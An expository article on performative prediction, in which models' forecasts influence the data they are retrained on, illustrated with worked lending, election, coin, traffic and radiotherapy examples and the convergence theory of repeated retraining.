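# Performative prediction and self-reinforcing data loops in systems that keep learning

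## Predictions that change the data they are judged by

Performative prediction is the area of machine-learning theory that studies forecasts that influence what they forecast. For example, a bank's estimate of a borrower's risk affects the terms of the loan, which affect whether the borrower can repay. When the next version of the model trains on data that includes these results, the model and its surroundings form a data loop. Researchers want to know whether such a loop stabilizes, where it does so, and what happens to its initial errors.

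*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the subject with the example of lending. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people of similar background borrow at a bank's standard rate and 100 of them default. The bank trains a model on these records, and the model predicts a 10% risk of default for each of the next 1,000 similar borrowers. The bank considers this high, so it adds an interest surcharge that grows with the predicted risk. More expensive loans are harder to repay. If the surcharge causes another 0.4% of the borrowers to default for every percentage point of predicted risk, 140 of the second 1,000 default, including 40 who would have repaid at the standard rate.

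The bank retrains on the newest records. These show a default rate of 14%, so the second model predicts 14% and the surcharge goes up. The higher surcharge causes 56 extra defaults among the third thousand, which makes 156 in all, so a third model will predict 15.6%.

Defaults have risen by more than half, while the model's error has fallen from 4 percentage points in its first version to 1.6 in its second. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes, the normal way to judge a model, will see steady improvement. The only evidence that the same people would have defaulted 10% of the time at the standard rate is in the oldest file, which a bank that always trains on fresh data no longer uses.

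A prediction is performative when the actions it prompts influence the outcome or data it is about. The loan score is self-fulfilling because it makes the event it warns of more likely. A video ranking is also self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that a platform prominently displays videos it expects a visitor to like, and prominence brings clicks. Their opposite case is a self-negating traffic prediction, where a service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there and they fill it.

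*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two hospital models. One flags patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, and staff respond with follow-up care that keeps some of them out of hospital. The other estimates the chance of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. If the models are judged only by whether their predictions come true, the readmission model looks less accurate the more readmissions it helps prevent, while the mortality model is counted as correct for deaths it may have helped cause.

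The sociologist Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from a forecast that was simply right by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For example, if a teacher's high opinion of a pupil produced the pupil's good results, a lower opinion would have led to worse ones, but if the opinion only reflected the pupil's talent, the results would have been the same. The people involved usually cannot tell which is happening, because in both cases the belief comes first and the outcome later matches it.

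Whether feedback is self-fulfilling or self-negating does not determine whether a loop is stable. In the bank's case, the rise shrinks from 40 extra defaults to 16, although the feedback is self-fulfilling throughout. A self-negating forecast can send the same drivers back and forth between two roads. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make the general point from control theory that reinforcing feedback can stabilise when something in the system saturates, and that balancing feedback does not guarantee stability.

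### What a model is and when it learns

A predictive model like the bank's turns features, the facts on file about an applicant, into a score. Its parameters, written θ in papers, are the numbers that training adjusts. The invented bank's model had only one, the group's predicted default rate, but a large model has billions. The loss measures how wrong a single prediction was, and training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the available data. If the loss is the squared difference between score and outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment), the best single score for a group is its average default rate, which is why the second model moved to 14%.

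The data distribution describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known outcomes, assumes that this distribution stays the same, so that success on past cases is a fair guide to success on future ones. Every time the bank changes the surcharge, it also changes the distribution, so the assumption fails.

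How much a model's effect on outcomes feeds back into its training depends on when it learns. If the bank had trained its model once and stopped, the score would still have been performative, and defaults would have stayed at 14% each year against a prediction of 10%. But there would have been no data loop, because the outcomes would never have re-entered training. A bank that retrains at intervals creates the loop, since it fits each new model to outcomes that the previous one influenced. A system can also learn continuously while in use, adjusting its parameters θ after every case or small batch. It usually does this with a gradient step, a small change of θ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Perdomo and colleagues analyse both complete retraining and single gradient steps.

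People also need time to react. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic adjusts to new route advice within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how best to respond to a scoring rule. A bank that updated its model daily would therefore learn largely from borrowers whose terms an older model had set.

### Three routes from a model to its own data

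The surcharge leaves applicants' files unchanged but makes an applicant with a given file more likely to default. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a benign case from American schools, where a model predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate and the schools spend more on them. The spending can change a pupil's chance of graduating but not their past grades. The schools want this performative effect, but that does not make the model easier to evaluate.

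A model can also change which people appear in its data and what features they have. Applicants who know that a bank rewards several open credit lines may open some without becoming any more able to repay. Other people leave the data altogether. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers: they stop using the product, its makers collect even less of their speech, and the next version may serve them worse. Pagan and colleagues also simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the single item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed at that size. This result depends heavily on the rule for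 newcomers, so it shows what such a loop can do but not how often real platforms behave like that.

A companion simulation had the opposite result. The system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and feedback removed the error because each round of recommendations produced new, accurate evidence of what users wanted. Whether feedback preserves a mistake depends a good deal on whether the loop keeps producing the observations that would correct it.

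A model's predictions can determine which outcomes get recorded. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and police record crime mostly where they patrol. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. Bail is a much-studied example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant who is jailed until trial has no chance to show what he or she would have done if released.

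Retraining on data the model has selected can mislead even if no person or outcome changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every loan applicant would repay. A feature equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to a ceiling B. Raising θ raises the score of the +1 applicants and lowers that of the −1 applicants by the same amount, and the bank lends to everyone with a score of zero or more. If the bank had every applicant's outcome, the best value would be θ = 0, because any higher value misjudges the majority. But if the bank starts with any θ above zero, it lends only to the +1 applicants, who all repay. Retraining once on their records alone moves θ to B, as far from the best value as it can go. The bank then rejects 90% of the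 applicants who would repay, while every loan it makes is repaid.

The case is deliberately extreme, because a model with one parameter cannot give both groups a high score. A bank that began at exactly θ = 0 would lend to everybody, see every outcome and stay at 0. The model can therefore settle at two different values even though the world does not change, and the initial value determines which one it reaches.

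Neither more data from accepted applicants nor a test on held-back records from them will expose the fault. Studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* found that evaluating credit models on approved applicants misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for the whole pool. Valdrighi and colleagues propose including rejected applicants in training. The bank assumes a range of possible repayment probabilities for each of them and trains the model against a pessimistic bound on the loss. This limits how far the model can be from one trained on complete records, though the limit loosens as the bank rejects a larger share of applicants or assumes wider ranges. In the team's lending simulations, the method came close to retraining with complete records. The bank still needs a basis for choosing the ranges, and the guarantee is loose if the bank knows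 nothing about the people it rejects.

A single lender can cause all of these effects at once when it raises some borrowers' rates, discourages others from applying, and never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid.

### Telling performativity from ordinary drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Populations age, and recessions raise defaults at every bank. Engineers call such change concept drift, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines as a change in the statistical properties of incoming data or in the relation between features and outcome. The definition does not mention causes. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) objects that most definitions in the field also omit them, and sorts drift by the part of the data-generating process that changed.

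The cause matters for a deployed system because it affects the remedy. Retraining lets the bank catch up after a recession, but if the surcharge caused the defaults, retraining raises the surcharge. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to the standard advice for drift, arguing that each update is likely to cause further drift.

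The bank cannot separate the two explanations using its records alone, because a rise from 10% to 14% would look the same under both. It can separate them by changing the predictions, for example by waiving the surcharge for a random tenth of its applicants and comparing them with the rest. Biggs regards such experiments as the strongest proof that a belief has fulfilled itself. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a test for data streams, in which cases keep arriving one after another.

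The CheckerBoard procedure temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a pattern. It divides the range of a feature into bands and predicts 1 and 0 in alternate bands, whatever the evidence. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 in the standard set-up, it swaps the 1s and 0s. Within each period it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see which kinds of case have become more common. If cases become more common when the pattern labels them correctly but not when it labels them wrongly, the predictions are probably responsible, because the effect of an outside cause would not be expected to follow the swaps. The procedure decides by applying a statistical test to the two sets of changes.

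In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method nearly always detected strong feedback but rarely detected weak feedback. In one series with self-negating feedback, it detected the feedback in every run at a strength of 0.01 (the amount by which each prediction shifted the odds of seeing similar cases), in half the runs at 0.001 and in 4% at 0.0001. Sudden outside drift had little effect unless it occurred more often than the predictions swapped. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe the false alarm rate, which ranged from 0% to 20%, as low, but the upper end seems high for a test with a significance threshold of 1%.

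ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the incoming features, detected the feedback from a simple threshold model even better than CheckerBoard did, but it also reacts to outside drift and cannot distinguish the two. DDM, another ordinary detector, raises an alarm when a model's errors increase. It missed the feedback in every scenario because the loop was making the model more accurate, and it would have missed the invented bank's loop for the same reason. None of these methods helps much once a loop has settled, because the distribution stops moving and there is no drift left to detect.

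CheckerBoard has not yet been tested on a real performative stream. The team found no suitable dataset, so they added artificial feedback to existing ones. Detection was near-perfect on water quality and loan data at all but the weakest setting, but the method detected nothing on credit-card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases are fraudulent. CheckerBoard also requires an operator to issue predictions it knows are wrong, which few hospitals or courts could accept.

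### From economic forecasting to machine learning

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Twenty years later, Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) gave sociology the term and illustrated it with a rumour of insolvency that ruins a sound bank by causing depositors to withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, he remarked, do not influence its orbit. Merton's prophecy starts out false, whereas the lender's first score of 10% was correct at the standard rate. But he also explained that such errors last because the prophet can cite events as proof, and he called the result "a reign of error". In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a published forecast can still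 come true, contrary to Morgenstern's argument. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I promise", which do something by being spoken. Researchers in statistics and machine learning largely ignored this work and continued to assume that predictions could not affect the source of the data. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in the first version of their paper. They let the deployed model influence the process that generates the data and kept the rest of supervised learning unchanged.

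## Performative stability and performative optimality

The 1954 proof concerns a single published number, such as an election forecast. Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose, again with invented figures, that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Each point above 50% in a published forecast lowers her share by a quarter of a point, because supporters who think she is safe stay at home. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 57.5%. If the pollster publishes 57.5% instead, fewer supporters stay at home and she gets about 58.1%. A forecast of 58% is correct, because it is 8 points above 50% and so lowers her share by 2 points, from 60% to 58%.

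Such a number exists even when voters react in much more complicated ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing. Let R(p) be the vote share that follows if the pollster publishes p. The drawing shows R as a curve inside a square, with both p and R(p) running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal where the result equals the forecast. The curve cannot start below the diagonal, because a vote share cannot be negative, and it cannot end above it, because a share cannot exceed 100%. If the curve is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it touches the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several forecasts at once.

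The argument requires continuity, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. If a large bloc of voters stayed home as soon as the forecast reached 50%, the curve could jump over the diagonal. The proof also doesn't show how to find the right number, and there may be more than one. A strong bandwagon effect, for example, could make either a forecast of victory or a forecast of defeat come true.

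Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters don't need continuity if they can choose forecasts at random, and he gave a method for finding such forecasts. Suppose that in a series of elections, the candidate loses whenever the forecast gives her a chance of 50% or more, and wins otherwise. No single forecast is right. But if a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%, the average forecast is 50% and the candidate wins half the time. A check that groups nearly equal forecasts together will find no error, although a check of the 49.9% forecasts alone would show that she won every time. Perdomo's general method runs an algorithm that corrects itself after every case, keeps all its versions, and uses a randomly chosen one for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number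 of cases the algorithm has run on.

### Two standards for a deployed model

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome for each person, so it affects the world by changing a whole distribution of data. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that follows when model θ is deployed. For the invented bank, θ is the predicted default rate, and D(θ) is a population in which a share of 0.1 + 0.4θ defaults. The basic framework assumes that deployment is the only cause of change and that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

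Write Risk(φ, D(θ)) for the average loss of a model φ on the data that model θ produces. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θₛ produces:

θₛ = argmin over φ of Risk(φ, D(θₛ))

Here "argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest. The data stay fixed while φ varies, so this describes a developer who collects the latest records, fits the best model to them and gets the current model back. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

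θₒ = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

The data now change with each candidate model, so a developer looking for θₒ has to work out what data each model would lead to and how well that model would do on those data. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg problem, in which one player moves first and anticipates how the others will respond.

The bank's stable prediction solves θ = 0.1 + 0.4θ, which gives 16.7%, the limit of its sequence of 10%, 14% and 15.6%. Hardt (2026) derives a general form of this result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose the average outcome is b times the prediction plus a stable signal s, which does not depend on the model. The stable prediction is then s/(1 − b). If b = 1 and s is nonzero, no stable prediction exists.

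In the poll, stability and optimality coincide. The result is a definite number, so a forecast equal to it has no error and cannot be improved. Predictions about individuals usually have some error however good they are, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model may also be too simple to express the best prediction. A model can then have the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it, while another model would have a lower loss on the data its own deployment would produce.

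Stability is also much easier to check. A developer only needs to retrain the model on data from the current deployment and compare the result with the deployed model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that certifying an optimum means comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce, and that nobody has such data without deploying the models or knowing the distribution map.

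### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on a feature x, equal to +1 or −1, and on the model's prediction. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the effect x would have without any model, and ε measures the performative effect. The loss is again the squared error, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

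If μ and ε are both 0.2, a developer who trains on data from before the model had any influence finds θ = μ = 0.2. The stable value solves θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value minimizes the average loss, PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², so θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333.

If heads comes up with frequency q and the model predicts p, the average loss is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the outcome, which is greatest at q = ½, and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong frequency. The figures below are for x = +1, and the case x = −1 mirrors them.

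| Model | θ | Predicted heads | Actual heads | Uncertainty | Wrong frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated, since it predicts heads with probability 0.83 when heads comes up 77% of the time. This exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it.

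A developer looking at data generated under the optimal model would think the model needed correcting. Retraining on those data gives θ = 0.267, which would lower the loss to 0.179 if the data stayed the same. But deploying the new model makes the coin less lopsided again, and the loss is 0.186, higher than before the correction. Further retraining leads back to the stable model.

The optimal model does not always exaggerate. With squared loss, the bank's performative risk is 0.1 + 0.2θ + 0.2θ², which is lowest when the bank predicts no defaults and adds no surcharge. One borrower in ten then defaults, so the prediction is wrong, but the risk is 0.1, compared with 0.139 at the stable prediction of 16.7%. In both examples, the optimal model moves the probability of the outcome away from 50%. Each round of retraining raises the bank's performative risk, which is the average loss per borrower,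 from 0.122 for the first model towards 0.139, because defaults become both more common and harder to predict.

Which standard is better depends partly on who uses the predictions. Someone deciding whether to bet on the coin would want the stable model's probabilities, because they can be taken at face value. The optimal model's only advantage is a lower average loss, which it achieves partly by changing what it predicts.

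### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions every stable model lies close to every optimal one. The distance between their parameters is at most

2Lε/γ

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. L limits how quickly a fixed model's loss can change as the data in a case change. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the parameters, and a loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex. On any fixed data, a model at distance d from the best one then has an average loss at least γd²/2 higher.

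Let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. For the model to be optimal, this reduction must be at least as large as the initial gap, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd. Dividing by d gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

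For the coin, ε is 0.2 and γ is 2. If θ is capped at 0.5 to keep predictions valid probabilities, L is 1. The bound is then 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. The theorem bounds a distance between parameters. A similar guarantee about performative risk also requires that the loss not change too quickly with θ.

The bound is useful only when it is small compared with the range of available models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In a simple version, θ lies between −10 and 10, and deploying θ makes every data point z equal to 0.75θ. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, which can be negative. The first term lowers the loss when θ has the same sign as z, and lowers it more when θ is larger in magnitude, while the second term raises the loss as θ moves away from zero.

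If θ = 10, the data sit at 7.5. A developer who treats the data as fixed finds that 7.5 is the best parameter and deploys it. The data then move to 5.6, the developer retrains to match, and the parameter keeps shrinking towards 0, which is the stable point. The starting model was the best one available, and each retraining step increases the performative risk, −0.25θ², from −25 to −14 to −8 and on towards 0. L is 10 in this example, so the bound allows a distance of 15 between the stable and optimal models, although no permitted model is more than 10 away from the stable point. Widening the range of θ can make the gap in risk arbitrarily large.

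The loss in that construction is artificial. Another of their examples is closer to an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy. The model predicts θx for a person with a positive feature x, and the outcomes average θx, with a spread that grows with the prediction. Every value of θ is stable, since the average outcome matches the prediction whichever value the developer chose. But the error grows with θ, so the optimal θ is 0. Miller and colleagues compare such cases to a pupil who hears that he will probably fail an exam and stops studying.

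Perdomo proved that, with yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, his randomized forecasts are performatively stable if they pass a suitable set of calibration checks. But on some distribution maps, a forecaster can pass every such check and still have a performative risk at least as high as that of any model in the comparison. The forecasts then match the frequencies exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. This is why he calls accuracy in the 1954 sense achievable but often undesirable.

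### Finding the optimum directly

Since repeated retraining leads at best to a stable model, a developer who wants the optimum needs another method. The optimum is easiest to find when the performative risk is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, so moving downhill leads to the bottom. A convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk, because the data also change with the model.

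Miller and colleagues found conditions that do. One is that ε is at most γ/(2β), where β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how quickly the loss's slope in θ changes as the data change. This bound is half the sensitivity below which repeated retraining is sure to converge under the standard assumptions. They also require mixture dominance, which compares the data from deploying a blend of two models with a pool of the data that each would produce separately. It holds if no fixed model has a higher average loss on the blend's data than on the pooled data.

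The performative risk can be convex however strong the feedback, if the model merely shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters. For example, a model that predicts the margin of victory in an election can affect the result, because a large predicted margin keeps voters at home. If the prediction shifts the actual margin by an amount linear in θ, the performative risk for squared or absolute error is convex at any strength of feedback.

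For effects that shift the data in this way, they propose estimating the distribution map first. The developer deploys randomly chosen models, records the resulting data, and uses regression to estimate how far the data move per unit of θ. After collecting more data under a neutral model with θ = 0, the developer can simulate the response to any model and search for the best one. If the model has d parameters and the data have a similar number of dimensions, reaching a risk within Δ of the optimum takes a number of samples proportional to d/Δ. Generic methods, which deploy slightly altered models and keep moving towards lower risk, need roughly d²/Δ².

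They tested this on a simulated lender whose applicants alter their features to get better scores. When feedback was weak, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the generic search had not fully converged after a million. Both produced more accurate classifiers than methods that seek a stable point. When feedback was far too strong for the theory to apply, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. This was a favourable test because the simulated applicants shifted their features by exactly ε times θ, the kind of response the method assumes. A real bank would not know in advance whether its customers' responses follow such a pattern, and it would also have to base loans on random scores during the first stage. Without such structure, there may be no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives evidence that the optimum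 is intractable in general, and that stable points also become hard to compute once feedback is strong enough.

### An accurate model that harms patients

The case for stability is that predictions match what happens after people act on them. In medicine, this match can conceal serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from those who would have gained most.

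An example with invented figures shows what someone monitoring the model would see. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and used to give them all radiotherapy. Six-month survival was 70% in the slow group and 50% in the fast group. The model predicts these rates, and the hospital now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group falls to 30%.

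The usual measure of how well a model separates patients is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because 20 more of every 100 patients in the fast group have died.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old policy. In their simplest setting, with two groups of patients and an old policy that treated everyone or no one, they worked out when a model is both. A rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit. If a hospital that treated everyone begins to reserve treatment for patients with good prospects, the rise signals harm. If it previously treated no one, the same rise signals benefit. A fall in AUC can also be good news, so a hospital that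 monitors only this number might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration gives a better warning in this example because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. The team proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore had no effect on patients' outcomes.

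But the warning disappears if the hospital responds to it by retraining. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a single deployment, so this step goes beyond their analysis, though it uses the same invented figures. The new model predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 30% for the fast group. The hospital still treats only the slow group, and survival matches the predictions exactly. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, so further retraining will not change it. It is also performatively optimal for squared loss, because treating the fast group would raise their survival to 50%, and outcomes with even odds are the hardest to predict.

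The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but its medical assumptions are realistic. The team simulated a range of plausible treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, but they did not show that a hospital had deployed one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a self-fulfilling prediction of death can also hide medical progress. An ECMO machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors stopped offering ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients with a predicted survival below 10%, they would not notice improvements in it that might have saved those patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that such a prediction can obstruct learning even when it changes no outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died despite it, nobody can tell from the record what the treatment would have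 done.

The natural reply is that performative stability was never meant to measure welfare. Perdomo and colleagues defined it as a form of self-consistency and stated from the start that it neither implies minimal performative risk nor follows from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. On this view, the mistake is to treat a model's agreement with its own data as a reason to approve of its effects. The reply seems right about the definition, but it leaves the hospital without a standard, since in the example the optimal model was no better for patients than the stable one.

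Miller and colleagues suggest including welfare in the loss by adding a penalty for undesirable outcomes, such as a high average default rate. They show that this does not change the stable points. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every model being compared and cannot affect the choice. The penalty does change the optimum. If the hospital's loss also counts one unit for each death, the best model predicts just over 60% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. That is high enough to get them treated, although only 50% of them survive. The patients are better off, but only because the model misleads their doctors, and retraining on the results would correct the prediction and end the treatment again.

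Changing the treatment rule would be simpler. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate how a patient would fare with and without treatment, and trials that randomly select which clinicians receive the model's predictions. Both approaches measure the effect of the decision, which comparing predictions with outcomes cannot do alone.

A forecaster cannot always avoid questions of welfare by aiming only for accuracy. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies networks of people who react to predictions about one another, and finds that accuracy and social welfare can conflict. When feedback is strong enough, several different predictions would each come true if published, with different consequences for the people concerned. The forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and publishing one also means choosing its outcome over the others.

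## When repeated retraining converges

The invented bank's predictions of 10%, 14% and 15.6% approach the stable value of 16.7% because each round of retraining removes 60% of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining behaves like this whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their theorem concerns a loss that is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and a distribution map with sensitivity ε. If

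ε < γ/β

then exactly one model is performatively stable, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. An update that always shrinks distances by such a factor is called a contraction. The speed depends on how far the ratio εβ/γ lies below 1. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds bring the model to within 1% of its initial distance, while at 0.9 this can take 44 rounds.

### What the assumptions mean

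The bank's sensitivity is how far its data move, measured by earth mover's distance, divided by how far its model moves. When the bank's default rate rises from 14% to 15.6%, 1.6% of the cases move from 0 (repaid) to 1 (defaulted), so the data move 0.016. The models that produced those two rates predicted 10% and 14%, so the model moves 0.04, and the sensitivity is 0.016 / 0.04 = 0.4. The limit ε has to hold for every pair of models, which rules out sudden jumps such as the election in which the candidate loses as soon as the forecast reaches 50%.

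Strong convexity also means that, on fixed data, the slope of the average loss at a distance D from its lowest point is at least γD. A loss with a flat bottom is not strongly convex, and neither is one that slopes steadily in one direction.

In this theorem, the smoothness β limits how quickly the slope changes with both the parameters and the data. Because β caps the curvature and γ is its minimum, the threshold γ/β is at most 1. For the bank's squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold is 1 and a sensitivity of 0.4 is well below it.

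The value of ε means little by itself because it depends on the units of the parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that a developer cannot meet the condition by changing those units, because εβ/γ stays the same.

### Why retraining brings models together

Let G(θ) be the model a developer gets by retraining on the data that θ produces. The proof shows that if two deployed models, θ and θ′, are a distance d apart, then G(θ) and G(θ′) are less than d apart.

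On the data from θ′, the average loss is lowest at G(θ′), so its slope there is zero. (The published proof also covers models at the edge of the permitted range, where the slope may not be zero.) Now replace these data with the data from θ. Sensitivity limits the shift in the data to εd, and smoothness limits the resulting change in slope to β times that. The slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βεd. But on the new data the lowest point is G(θ), and strong convexity makes the slope at a distance D from the lowest point at least γD. If D is the distance between the two retrained models, then

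γD ≤ βεd, and so D ≤ (εβ/γ)d

A sharply curved loss keeps the two retrained models close together, but they end up further apart if the data change a lot in response to the deployed model. The ratio εβ/γ determines which effect is stronger.

If the ratio is below 1, the steps between successive models shrink geometrically, so the sequence converges to a stable model. There cannot be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

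Under these conditions the starting point does not matter. The bank would end up at 16.7% whether its first prediction was 2% or 60%, so retraining would correct an early error in the model. The effect of using a model would remain, since 6.7 of those 16.7 percentage points are defaults caused by the surcharge.

### An example with one number

Perdomo and colleagues use a one-parameter example to show that the limit on ε is exact. The model predicts a single number θ, the loss is squared error, and the average outcome is 1 + bθ. In the notation of the previous section, the stable signal is 1 and the feedback strength is b. The sensitivity ε is the absolute value of b. Retraining replaces θ with 1 + bθ, so each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by ε, and no general guarantee for plain retraining can give a faster rate.

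| b | Predictions, starting from 0 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 | 10 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, never reached |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

Positive feedback makes the predictions climb towards the stable point from one side, and negative feedback makes them overshoot it each time. They converge equally fast if b has the same size. At b = 0.9 the feedback multiplies the stable signal tenfold, and after five rounds the model has covered only two-fifths of the distance. A developer who looked at the shrinking steps might stop much too early. (The next section deals with ratios above 1.)

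Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a realistic example of negative feedback, a service that predicts journey times. If it predicts a long trip, fewer people take the route and the trip becomes shorter. In an illustration with invented figures, the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and would take 45 in rain, but each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to save half a minute. If the service predicts 45 minutes in rain, the trip takes 37.5. After retraining, it predicts 37.5 and the trip takes 41.25. Further retraining converges to a stable prediction of 40. In this model, the weather and the prediction fully determine the trip time, so the stable prediction has no error and is also optimal.

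### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Retraining can fail to converge even when feedback is weak if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a loss of yθ, where y is the outcome, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every outcome equal to εθ. If ε is 0.01 and the developer first deploys θ = 0.3, the outcomes are all 0.003, and the parameter that minimizes 0.003θ is −1, the lowest value available. Deploying −1 makes the outcomes −0.01, and the best parameter is now 1. The loss is linear in θ, so each change in the sign of y moves its minimum to the other end of the range. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, as it would for any positive ε. The value 0 is both stable and optimal, but retraining never reaches it unless it starts there.

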